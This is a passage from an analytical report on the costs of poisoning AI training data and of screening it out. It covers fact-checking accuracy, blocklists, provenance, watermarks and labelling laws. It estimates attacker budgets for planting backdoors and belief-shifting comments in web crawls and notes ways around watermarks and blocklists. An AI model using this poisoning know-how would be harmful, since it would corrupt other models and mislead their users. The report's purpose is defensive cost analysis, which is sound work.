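| All seven models | 1.45 | 6.40 | 11.46 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratio varies so widely mainly because the price of writing does. Grok's articles cost one thirty-third as much to write as Gemini's but only 40% more to check. DeepSeek charges 0.07 cents for a 1,000-token article from its cheapest model, and the average check would cost about 250 times that.

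Web search makes up about two thirds of the cost because the researchers priced each search at 2.5 cents, a commercial service's rate, even if it returned nothing. At that price, 11.46 cents buys fewer than five searches, so one search must often have been used to check several claims.

Other services charge much less. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), a report on a system that checks claims with pictures, lists a price of 0.3 cents per image search. At that price per search, the average VEX-Bench check would have cost about 8 cents, or five times the cost of writing. A laboratory with its own crawler could perhaps search its own index for even less. But even with free searches, checking one of Grok's articles would cost more than 50 times as much as writing it, because the checking model has to read so much.

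These are the costs of a check whose accuracy nobody measured. Huang and colleagues treat the agent's verdicts as signals rather than as the truth. They report only that articles that looked expensive to verify tended to have more claims the agent could not settle. Two people also scored 100 articles on qualities such as how authoritative the sources seemed and how hard the claims would be to verify. Their agreement on the authority of the sources exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But they worked from the text alone, without searching, so they agreed only on how authoritative the sources appeared.

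### How often automatic checkers are right

Chen and colleagues tested their checker on 491 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. The checker chose among four verdicts, and with the best of the four models tested, it was right 76.9% of the time. With GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4o, it was right 74% to 75% of the time and cost 0.4 and 7 cents a claim respectively, excluding the cost of searches. On a second set of 199 claims, which required it to search the open web, its accuracy was between 47% and 63%. The two sets also differ in other ways, and models from late 2026 would probably do better on both.

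Finding the evidence seems to be harder than judging it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier systems that were right 54% to 73% of the time when they found their own evidence and more than 81% of the time when people selected it for them. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 31 points when a system had to search complete document collections. Searching for longer did not reliably help. An agent that made eight to eleven model calls per claim scored four and six points higher than a single pass on two datasets and five points lower on a third, and all three differences could have been due to chance.

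A planted claim may be harder to check than an average one. In the tests by Niwa and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 77% of supplementary claims but only 67% of those that directly answered the question, as an attacker's false claim is likely to do. The text around a claim can also mislead a small model. An open Japanese model rated 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim and the relevant evidence, but 93% when also given the rest of the answer, although it was told to judge only the claim. The two commercial models' verdicts barely changed. A developer who uses a small model should therefore give it each claim without the surrounding text.

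Errors add up when a page contains many claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built an agent that reads whole documents instead of search snippets and tested it on sentences from machine-written research reports. It was right 83.4% of the time, at $1.16 a claim, and recognised 88.2% of the supported claims. If a page makes ten true claims and the agent's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts all ten is 0.882 to the tenth power, or 28%. A developer who rejected every page containing a claim the agent didn't accept would therefore lose 72% of these accurate pages. Rejecting only pages with a clearly refuted claim would save many of them but would also let more falsehoods through.

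An attacker can also plant supporting evidence by putting the same false date on several sites, and an automated checker may then treat one site as confirmation of another. VEX-Bench assumes that nobody has manipulated the search results. Niwa and colleagues guarded against unreliable evidence by accepting only sources from 1,397 approved domains, such as those of ministries, newspapers and listed companies. Their annotators then could not settle 29% of the claims, although almost every claim came with candidate pages to read. Claims about a minor official or a small company would probably be even harder to settle this way, and those are the subjects with the least other text to counter a planted claim.

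### What people cost and how well they do

The time a person needs to check a claim varies more than a hundredfold. At the fast end, *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of errors in chatbot answers, reports that people checked about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. *VeriTrail* (2025) reports pay of $15 to $20 an hour for similar work, which at the *MUCH* speed would come to 4 to 6 cents a claim. Two models labelled the whole *MUCH* dataset for roughly $50, a job that would take a person about 100 hours.

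Claims that require research take much longer to check. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 ordinary readers checked claims in data-driven articles. They needed about four minutes per verdict, even with software to help, and gave up on 11% of the claims as unverifiable. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) puts an expert's time at six minutes and $4.30 per fact, compared with two seconds and 0.3 cents for a model.

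Niwa and colleagues paid a professional firm about $7.50 to check each claim. Three annotators judged every claim, at about $2.50 per judgement. They didn't have to search, because software had already collected about nine candidate pages per claim. At 11.3 claims each, chatbot answers cost about $85 apiece to check. For the *DeepFact* benchmark, specialists and researchers spent more than 400 hours checking 944 sentences, or about 25 minutes per sentence, including several rounds of review.

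People agree well when they can see the evidence. When Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators the passage behind each of 50 verdicts, all the labels matched for 94% of the claims. Agreement can be much lower on difficult claims. In *VeriTrail*, it fell to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance, for claims that left at least one annotator unsure.

Specialists may also miss errors planted on purpose. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level training to check reports in their own fields and hid 143 test claims in the text. The researchers had altered 120 of these claims to make them false. The experts judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly, although they knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Calling every test claim unsupported would have scored 84%.

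The experts then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three automated checkers, each better than the last, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. They corrected many of their own mistakes and rarely adopted the checkers' errors. A developer who can afford human review would therefore do better to have people examine a machine's evidence than start from scratch.

There are far too few fact-checkers to check a web crawl by hand. *FACTors* (2025), a dataset covering 39 fact-checking organisations, shows that together they published just over 20,000 reports in their peak year. If each report dealt with one web page, a year's work would cover one page in 100,000 of a single Common Crawl release.

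### The bill for a whole crawl

Checking 2 billion pages at 20 cents each, slightly more than VEX-Bench's average, would cost $400 million. That is nearly ten times the cost of training a 500-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 21 million GPU-hours, or $42 million at $2 an hour. If human annotators checked the pages and each page cost $85, as each chatbot answer did, the total would be $170 billion.

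Developers don't need to check every page this way. The table shows how the total cost changes if checking costs 20 cents a page, or 2 cents a claim for a page with ten claims.

| What the developer checks | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every page | 2 billion pages | $400 million |
| Political pages | 120 million pages | $24 million |
| Pages that pass the ordinary filters | 100 million pages | $20 million |
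| Political pages that pass the filters | 6 million pages | $1.2 million |
| Claims that appear on at least 100 pages | at most 200 million claims | at most $4 million |
| A random sample | 300,000 pages | $60,000 |

The easiest way to save money is to check claims only after the ordinary filters have run. If those filters keep 5% of pages, roughly Dolma 3's rate for deduplicated text, checking first wastes 95% of the money on pages that will be discarded anyway.

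Checking only sensitive subjects saves a similar amount, but it would miss planted praise for products such as a mattress or a car. The table's figure for political pages, 6%, is the share of Dolma 3 documents that Ceron and colleagues classed as slanted.

A random sample can estimate how much of a corpus is false, but it is a poor way to find planted pages. If a share f of the pages is planted, the chance that a sample of n pages includes at least one is:

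**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 20,000 of 2 billion pages are planted, f is 1 in 100,000. The developer would have to check about 300,000 pages for a 95% chance of including even one planted page, and could easily miss it among the checker's false alarms. Sampling by site works better against an attacker with a large site. Checking 20 pages on each of 100,000 sites would cost $400,000 and would very likely expose a network like Pravda if its sites were among them. Sampling by site would do little against comments scattered over thousands of blogs.

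An attacker needs to repeat a false claim, so a developer could check only the repeated claims, and each of them only once. Two billion pages with ten claims each contain 20 billion claims, so at most 200 million different claims can appear on 100 pages or more. Checking all of those would cost no more than $4 million. The developer would also need a model to list the claims on every page, which might cost about $800,000 if it takes as much computing as labelling the pages with Qwen2.5 32B.

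When Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues had their agent check ten related claims together, the cost fell from $1.16 to $0.21 a claim, and accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%.

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, a dose of 260,000 tokens contained 40 planted exchanges, each repeated about 130 times. A developer who recognised the repetition could check all 40 for $4, even at 10 cents each. The method fails if the software doesn't recognise reworded versions as the same claim, or if the subject is so obscure that a few dozen pages are enough to change the model's answer.

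Fact-checking cannot catch planted text that makes no false claims. A backdoor document that consists of ordinary prose, a trigger phrase and random tokens may make none, and propaganda can mislead with accurate facts.

The cost of checking one article therefore supports the premise that screening costs more than writing, but $400 million is a poor estimate of what a developer would have to spend. A large laboratory could afford the few million dollars needed to check widely repeated claims or the political pages most likely to reach the model. Those checks would still leave mistakes on the checked pages and rare falsehoods on the rest.

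### Review by volunteers

Developers also benefit from a great deal of human checking they don't pay for. Wikipedia's editors catch most vandalism within a day, and forum moderators delete spam, often before a crawler arrives. Researchers review papers for scientific journals, usually without pay.

Machine-written text makes checking claims harder. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia volunteers founded in 2023. Its members used to look mainly for stock phrases. Now they also open the cited sources, because AI-written text may cite a real document and misdescribe it. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, an AI-written passage cited real German and French sources that had little to do with the subject, and the French one was about a different species. Finding this out meant consulting sources in two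 foreign languages for an article that very few people read.

The group's guide recommends that volunteers who find one bad passage look through the same editor's other recent contributions. One member has built a tool that compares citations with the claims they are meant to support, but Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the group, says it makes mistakes too.

In March 2026 Wikipedia barred editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Editors may still use a model to polish their own writing or help with translation. The headline of IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus".

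Another rule lets administrators quickly delete pages that show clear signs of machine generation. This saves work because nobody has to show that the text is false. But 林 notes that even a very high score from an AI detector is not enough to justify quick deletion, so a person still has to find other signs.

It is unclear how many extra hours Wikipedia's volunteers spend because of AI-written text. Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) links bans to the strain on volunteers, but bans also deal with ordinary vandalism and spam, so the total number of bans does not measure AI-written text.

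In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students with reviewing experience took 95.6 minutes to check a scientific paper unaided and found 5.6 of the problems on a reference list. With a machine-written report on the paper's claims, they took 24.8 minutes and found 9.4. The model calls for each report cost $3.20. Software can save reviewers a lot of time, but each reviewer still spends about 25 minutes on a paper, even one that someone generated in a few minutes.

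### Who pays for the checking

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. *AI Debt* (2026) applies the idea to people who hand in AI-written work without checking it. They save time, but judges, teachers, reviewers and colleagues have to find and correct the errors. A Wikipedia volunteer who spends an evening checking a false paragraph about a beetle is in the same position as those readers.

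Volunteer corrections are a positive externality for AI developers. When that volunteer deletes the paragraph, every model later trained on the article becomes slightly more reliable, but the developers pay the volunteer nothing. Like a single planted document, a single correction can reach every developer who copies Wikipedia.

Some money goes to Wikipedia. Its co-founder, Jimmy Wales, told AFP that AI companies should pay their fair share because the servers needed to handle millions of automated requests cost money. InternetUA reports that several large technology companies have signed agreements with Wikipedia, which has also begun to block crawlers that behave badly. But Wales's argument about server costs doesn't cover the hours that editors spend checking sources.

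Chatbots may also make it harder for Wikipedia to find new editors, because someone who reads a chatbot's summary never sees the button for editing the article. Visits by people have fallen by 8% while visits by AI bots have grown. Wales calls the fall significant but not catastrophic. Wikipedia depends on donations rather than advertising, so it doesn't lose revenue with every missing visitor.

If the volunteers did less, planted text would stay online longer and crawlers would collect more of it. Replacing their work would be expensive, since checking ten claims in each of a million articles would cost $75 million at $7.50 a claim. A developer that paid for this and left the corrections on the public site would improve its competitors' training data as much as its own, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to pay.

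## Checking where a text came from

A developer who can't afford to check a page's claims can still check its provenance, the evidence of who published it and when. Judging provenance can be much cheaper than checking the text itself, because one decision about a website covers every page on it. Suppose a journalist charges $300 to investigate a site for a day. By November 2025 Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site, so investigating that site would cost less than a cent per page, compared with about 20 cents to check one page's claims. For a blog with five pages, a day's investigation would cost $60 per page.

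### Blocklists and trust ratings

A blocklist names domains whose pages the developer discards, and applying one takes hardly any computing. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* describes matching 306 domains linked to the Pravda network against 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents in 1,482 hours of processor time. At an assumed 5 cents an hour, that is $74, or about a quarter of a cent per million documents. Labelling the same pages with Essential AI's small model would cost roughly 3,000 times as much.

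Drawing up the list is harder. Brandizzi's search matched nearly two million documents from 2024 alone, but only about 2.68% of all the matches counted as hard-core propaganda. Brandizzi did not analyse the English matches, and two thirds of the rest were in Ukrainian or Slovak. "Pravda" means "truth", and Ukraine and Slovakia each have an established newspaper with that word in its name, so the matches probably include a good deal of ordinary journalism. In Nemotron, a corpus from the chip company NVIDIA, the high-quality part contained 30 matches per million documents and the low-quality part only 2. Brandizzi takes this as a sign that quality filters miss subtle propaganda, but it might also be because many of the matches were real newspapers.

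Developers can borrow lists from people who know the local media. *TildeOpen LLM* reports using one from Latvia's broadcasting regulator and also looking through the 300 most common domains in each of 34 languages, or about 10,000 domains. At three minutes each, that would take one person about 500 hours.

Trust ratings grade sites instead of banning some outright. NewsGuard's journalists score each site on nine criteria. According to *Friends as Sensors* (2026), earlier research found that these scores were stable over time and consistent with other ratings, and that even ordinary people's ratings tracked the judgments of professional fact-checkers. Researchers have merged six such databases to give each of 11,520 news domains a single score. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses these scores to test software that rates domains automatically.

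A rating describes the source, and a source with a harmless record can still publish a false story. In February 2026 the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, reported a phone call in which President Zelenskyy supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the front was collapsing. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reporting the call, which probably never happened. Twenty Pravda sites repeated the story. A blocklist could catch those sites, but there would have been no reason to put Radio Prima on it.

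### Answering a blocklist with a new domain

The EU began sanctioning RT in March 2022. On 6 March, RT registered swentr.site, whose name is "rtnews" spelled backwards. Four years later, DFRLab could still open the site throughout the EU, although several internet providers blocked rt.com. Each member state has to carry out the blocking itself, so the delay had little to do with the price of updating a list. An AI developer can exclude a site from training data by adding a line to a file.

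A new domain costs about $10 a year. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes the American Sunlight Project, which investigated 108 new Pravda domains and subdomains and put the total at 182. If all 108 were separate domains, they would cost at most about $1,080 a year. If an analyst paid $50 an hour took two hours to find and confirm each one, blocklist maintainers would spend ten times as much, $10,800. Subdomains cost the attacker nothing, but one blocklist entry for the parent domain blocks them all.

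The comparison is less bad for developers than it looks, because they can share one blocklist and apply it after the pages are collected. A corpus builder can use this month's list on pages crawled a year ago, so a new domain has to go unnoticed for that whole year to get into the training data. To get into retrieval results, it may have to go unnoticed for only a day. The crawler also has to find each new domain, and it was slow to pick up Pravda's English site. Some replacement domains are also easy to find, such as RT's mirror sites, which share server addresses with rt.com.

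Blocking a site fails more often because other sites carry the same text. The Decoder notes this about Pravda, and Waight and colleagues found it with Chinese state media.

### Licensed archives

A developer can also license text directly from its publisher. The publisher supplies the files, so no impostor or commenter can add text on the way. A licence can also restore reputable pages that publishers have withheld from crawlers.

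News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI in 2024 that covers current and archived articles from its main news titles. The deal is reportedly worth $250 million (The Media Copilot, 2026, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*). Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Condé Nast has also signed with Meta, for an undisclosed sum. In other contracts, such as the one between Amazon and the British publisher Reach, the payment depends on usage (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*).

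Suppose $50 million a year bought 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens each, or $5 per article per year. The articles would supply 10 billion tokens, a thousandth of a 10-trillion-token corpus, and licensing the whole corpus at that rate would cost $50 billion a year. Licensed text can therefore improve a corpus but not replace the web. The $50 million may also not be mainly for training. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 of these deals, told The Media Copilot that training is now the main focus of only 40% to 50% of them, down from the vast majority in 2024. The others focus on text that chatbots look up when they answer.

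A licence guarantees where a text came from, but not that it is accurate. Meta has signed content deals with CNN and Fox News, and in July 2026 with Newsmax, whose archive it may use to train its search tools, according to MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026). These outlets often give conflicting accounts of the same events.

### Older snapshots

Nobody can add a page to a crawl that has finished, so a developer who uses an old Common Crawl release knows that every page in it existed by the date the crawl ended. If that date is before 2022, almost none of the pages came from a language model. The date printed on a page is much weaker evidence, because whoever writes the page can choose it. Old releases are free to download, so the developer pays only for storage and processing.

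Old data releases do not protect against lies that people wrote by hand, and state-controlled outlets supplied a larger share of English FineWeb pages in early 2017 than in mid-2025. A model trained only on old text would also know nothing of recent events. Old releases may be more useful for comparison with newer text. If a dozen pages from 2026 give a new opening date for a bridge built in 1931, and no earlier snapshot supports it, the date is worth checking.

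### Signatures and content credentials

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret key. The publisher's software reduces the file to a short number, called a hash, and signs that number with the secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so the check fails.

Content credentials are signed records attached to media files. For a picture, the camera or editing program records who made it and how it has changed since. The main standard comes from a coalition called C2PA. Anthropic commits in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to putting signed records in the files Claude generates, where the format allows it. For text, it relies on watermarks.

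Copying plain text from a signed page does not copy the signature, and extraction software keeps only a page's main text. A developer would therefore have to check signatures before extraction and then track which passages came from which signed page. This would take little computing. The larger burden would fall on millions of site owners, who would have to set up keys mostly for the benefit of AI companies. Until most honest sites do so, developers have no reason to reject a page just because it is unsigned. A valid signature is also only a weak reason to accept a page, because propagandists can sign pages too.

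### Watermarks in generated text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. At most points in a sentence, several tokens could reasonably come next. As Sebastian Raschka explains, software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to give each candidate a pseudorandom score, and favours candidates with good scores. A reader doesn't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether good ones appear more often than they would by chance.

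A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the key marks half the candidate tokens at each step as favoured. Ordinary text then contains about 50% favoured tokens. Suppose watermarked text contains 60%.

| Length of text | Favoured tokens, ordinary | Favoured tokens, watermarked | Chance that ordinary text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 25 | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 200 tokens | 100 | 120 | about 1 in 350 |
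| 1,000 tokens | 500 | 600 | less than 1 in a billion |

The planted comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation were about 50 tokens long, so a watermark of this strength would be useless against them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the EU's code of practice on marking sets its threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

Watermarking requires no extra tokens, so it adds little to the provider's costs. Checking for it is harder, since a developer screening a crawl would need a detector from every provider. Anthropic's key also shows only how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text, according to a company statement quoted by Android Authority. The signal is weaker in factual passages, especially plain statements such as when a bridge opened, because they leave less choice of words. Heavy rewriting can remove the watermark. An attacker can avoid it more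 simply by downloading an open model, since whoever runs a model controls the software that picks the tokens.

A press release written by a person may carry Anthropic's watermark if Claude merely proofread or translated it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A developer who rejected all watermarked text would lose that press release but keep propaganda from a model that doesn't watermark its output.

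### Labelling laws

Three large jurisdictions now have laws on labelling machine-made content, but they treat text differently.

| Law | Start date | Duties for text |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems from 2 December 2026 | Providers add a machine-readable mark; publishers label some text on matters of public interest |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Services add a visible label, and a hidden one in a file's metadata |
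| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, postponed from January | None; the law covers images, video and audio |

A later regulation gave older systems in the EU four extra months to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). That period ended on 2 December 2026, so as of 5 December it is too early to say how many providers comply.

The European duty to publish a visible label doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. So a fully machine-written article can appear without a label, while an email that Claude only proofread carries a hidden mark, as Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*.

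AI companies bear most of the cost of complying with the laws, and developers who screen web text may benefit from the marks. The laws do little to prevent people from deliberately planting false text. Someone who conceals who runs a website is unlikely to label its articles, and metadata disappears when a person pastes text into a comment box. Even if everyone complied, the marks would identify only machine-written text, much of which is accurate.

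### Four hard cases

RT published its false article on biological laboratories under its own name, so the article's provenance is almost fully known. A signature would only have confirmed that it came from RT. To reject the article, a developer also has to judge RT's record. Blocking rt.com would remove the original but not the copies on other sites.

A news site can deserve its good rating and still carry a comment planted by a stranger. If the publisher signs whole pages, its signature covers the comment too. ISD found links to the Pravda network on otherwise ordinary websites, and some of the links were in comment sections. The remedy is to judge parts of a page separately. Graf and colleagues located comment sections by looking for traces of common comment software, and a developer could use the same traces to remove those sections. This would also remove useful discussion, such as a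 reader's correction of the article.

When someone buys an expired domain for its reputation, they keep the rating that the previous publisher earned. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier cases in which buyers took over the domains of defunct banks, or used lapsed domains to receive their former owners' email. A browser's security check won't reveal the change of owner, because the new owner can get a valid certificate. A signature might, if the public key is stored somewhere other than the domain. A cheaper method is to look up when the registration last changed owners and apply the old rating only to pages archived before then.

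Suppose a factory worker starts an anonymous blog and truthfully reports that the plant is dumping solvent in a river. The blog has no rating, licence or publishing history, and signing it could get the worker fired. Some systems treat missing information as a bad sign. *From Questions to Trust Reports* describes one that gives every unlisted domain a trust score of 0.0 and requires at least 0.7 to cite a page. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a Llama model rated a site's credibility as low because it could find no information about the site. That site did have a poor rating, but the model would presumably have given the same answer about the worker's blog.

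The worker could sign every post with a key that isn't linked to a name. Readers would know that one person wrote them all, and the worker could build a track record. A newspaper could also investigate and publish the story under its own name, as newspapers have long done for anonymous sources. Both take time, and the second requires an interested journalist.

Provenance can establish who published a text and when, but not whether the text is true. RT's fully attributed article is false, for example, while the anonymous blog is true. A publisher's record can only make a text more or less likely to be true.

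### Large publishers, small languages and new voices

Lists of trusted sources favour the outlets already on them. Raters have the most reason to assess widely read sites, and AI companies sign licences with publishers large enough to negotiate or sue. Kelly says that big publishers have lawyers and small ones mainly want people to find them, while those in the middle have neither advantage. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), the co-founder of an independent Australian publisher calls the large deals outliers. If chatbots learn mostly from established outlets and send readers to them, new outlets will find it harder to build the record they need to be trusted.

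A blocklist also gives power to whoever writes it. The TildeOpen team trusted a Latvian regulator, but a developer who used the official blocklist of a government that censors its press would remove independent reporting and keep the propaganda.

A developer can partly solve this by treating an unlisted site as unknown rather than untrustworthy. Dolma 3's builders repeat the best-scoring pages, and a developer could similarly give rated sites more weight without dropping the rest. An unrated blog about pruning roses can stay in the corpus at little risk. The developer can apply the stricter rule only to subjects that attackers care about, although the factory worker's report might well cover one of them.

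Collective licences could spread the money more widely. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take out such a licence, under a scheme similar to the way Spotify pays musicians (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). The scheme pays each publisher according to how an AI product uses its work, and small publishers would not need to negotiate alone. But the uses it counts include looking up a page or displaying it in an answer, so it may pay little for text that a model only learns from.

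Small languages have few professional raters, and in some, a ban on state media would remove a public broadcaster that supplies much of the good text. But they have much less text to judge. The TildeOpen team's Latgalian text comes to roughly 7.5 million words at the usual English ratio of words to tokens. One person could read it in about 500 hours, which would cost about $10,000 at $20 an hour.

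## Whether defence can keep pace as costs fall

The argument's sixth premise is that the gap between the cost of writing false text and the cost of screening it out is widening. The ratio of screening cost to writing cost is probably rising, because cheaper models reduce the whole cost of writing but only part of the cost of checking, which also requires web searches. But the gap in dollars is shrinking, because attackers already pay almost nothing for text, while developers can still save a lot on screening.

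### The attacker's budget

Dolma 3 is the best corpus for putting numbers into the two cost formulas, because its builders published their document counts and Graf and colleagues simulated an attack on its filters. An attacker who posts comments on other people's pages pays F + (n/p)(g + d). For a backdoor, the terms are roughly these:

| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| F, fixed costs | $600 | Assumed: one small training run as a rehearsal |
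| n, documents needed | 250 | Measured, but with documents over 30 times as long as a comment |
| p, chance that a posted comment gets in | 4% | Simulated, without moderators or spam filters |
| g, writing one comment | 0.01 cents | List price of the cheapest model, with a 500-token prompt |
| d, posting one comment | 10 cents | Assumed |

An attacker could rehearse by training a model on planted text, to test the wording before posting any. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, in about nine hours on four machines. If each machine had eight GPUs renting for $2 an hour each, the run would cost about $576.

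The backdoor then costs about $1,200, including less than a dollar for writing. The cost rises to about $2.1 million if posting a comment costs a dollar, moderators delete nine in ten, and the effect depends on total tokens rather than the number of documents, because the attacker must then post about 2.1 million comments. A hobbyist could afford $1,200, but probably only a government or a large company would pay $2.1 million.

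The cost of shifting a belief is even less certain. In Graf and colleagues' smallest model, 260,000 planted tokens raised the preference for one company over another by 9.5 points. Those tokens were also 0.01% of the model's training text. For Olmo 3, which trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, the two ways of stating the dose give very different budgets:

| Aim | Comments that must survive | Comments to post | Cost at 10 cents each |
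|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, 250 documents | 250 | 6,300 | $630 |
| Belief, 260,000 tokens | 5,200 | 130,000 | $13,000 |
| Belief, 0.01% of all tokens | 11.8 million | 300 million | $30 million |

Common Crawl's November 2026 release has about 75 million pages with comments, assuming the share of pages with comments is the same as in the release that Graf and colleagues sampled. The attacker in the last row would need to post four comments on each of these pages. One comment per page would supply 0.0025% of Olmo 3's training text.

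The experiments suggest that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data, at least in small models. If planted text mainly competes with other text on the same question, the real cost is probably close to the figure in the middle row for an obscure company and far higher for a famous one.

An attacker with a website could write longer texts. Supplying 0.01% of the corpus would take 590,000 surviving articles of 1,000 tokens. At the 5% survival rate for text without copies, Common Crawl would have to archive about 12 million articles. The cheapest model could write them for roughly $8,000. But Common Crawl archived only about 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English site in a year, and at that rate archiving 12 million would take almost 300 years.

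### The defender's bill

The defender pays N(s + r·h) + L. Dolma 3's builders ran only the first step in the table below, and the other steps are plausible additions.

| Step | Documents | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filters | 252.6 billion | $11,300 | Measured |
| Labels from a small model | 9.7 billion | $78,000 | Measured speed, assumed GPU price |
| Claim checks on one in 1,000 documents in the final mix | 3.15 million | $563,000 | VEX-Bench's average of 17.86 cents; the share is assumed |
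| Good text lost | – | $0 | Assumed, because two thirds of the cleaned documents went unused |

Screening would cost about $650,000 in total, more than 500 times the cost of the $1,200 backdoor. Training a 500-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens costs about $42 million, so screening would add 1.6% to the training cost. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would cost about $350,000, so screening would cost almost twice as much as training. A developer training a model that small would do better to use a corpus that someone else has already screened.

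The leading laboratories have far larger budgets. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it spends $650,000 in about nine minutes.

Checking claims would do little against the backdoor, because it need not involve any false claim. Rules aimed at comments would work better. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comment sections, and also comparing snapshots of the same page and flagging pages where visitors have added text between crawls. If such a rule cost as much to run as all of Dolma 3's existing rules, the developer would pay another $11,300. That is still nine times what the attacker pays, but the rule would make posting comments much less effective for every attacker.

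### How fast models are getting cheaper

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the cost of using AI to complete tasks to a fixed standard was falling 13-fold a year. In February, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) had put the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share that December. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

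Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu compared the list prices of models of equal ability, as measured by benchmark scores, and found that the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months.

The estimates differ mainly because Epoch tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed standard, whereas Zhu's index covers models across the whole range of ability. Zhu's data also did not establish that the price per completed task fell, but they included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch's result. Epoch's approach is the better guide here because attackers and developers can both choose the cheapest model that is good enough for the task.

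A cheap model may be good enough to write false text but not to screen it out. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares two OpenAI models released eleven weeks apart that year. The newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5 and beat it on 9 of 23 benchmarks. But on a test of recalling details from long inputs, Luna scored 41.3% to GPT-5.5's 81.5%. Fact-checking requires comparing a claim with several long web pages, so developers may still need an expensive model after attackers can switch to a cheap one.

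### Searches, wages and posting

When Huang and colleagues checked articles for VEX-Bench, about two thirds of the cost went on web searches at 2.5 cents each. The table shows how the average costs would change if models became ten times cheaper, first with searches still at 2.5 cents and then at 0.3 cents, the lowest price quoted earlier.

| Scenario | Writing | Checking | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
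| As measured | 1.45 cents | 17.86 cents | 12 | 16.4 cents |
| Models ten times cheaper | 0.15 cents | 12.10 cents | 83 | 12.0 cents |
| Searches at 0.3 cents as well | 0.15 cents | 2.02 cents | 14 | 1.9 cents |

In the middle row, the ratio is almost seven times as high as before, but each check costs the developer a third less. The 3.15 million checks in the Dolma 3 example would cost $381,000 instead of $563,000, or about $63,000 if searches were cheap too. The same fall in model prices would save the attacker 60 cents on the 6,300 comments needed for a backdoor.

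Search prices therefore matter more to the developer than model prices. The 0.3 and 2.5 cents are prices for different services, so we can't infer a trend from them. A laboratory that searches its own crawl pays for hardware instead, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023.

Wages are unlikely to fall the way computing prices do, so human fact-checking will probably stay expensive, at around $7.50 a claim, and so will attacks that rely on paying people to open accounts and post. The greater danger for developers is that AI agents take over the attackers' work. If agents could register accounts and write comments relevant enough to get past moderators, the cost of each comment might fall from 10 cents to 1 cent, and the 6,300 comments would cost $63 instead of $630. Site owners can use cheaper models for moderation too,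 but many small blogs will keep their software's default settings.

### Larger corpora and larger models

Ma argues that the scientific community can keep filtering papers only while it can afford the total cost, which is the cost of checking one paper times the number of papers. For AI developers, the cost of checking each document, the number of documents and the budget for checking them are all changing.

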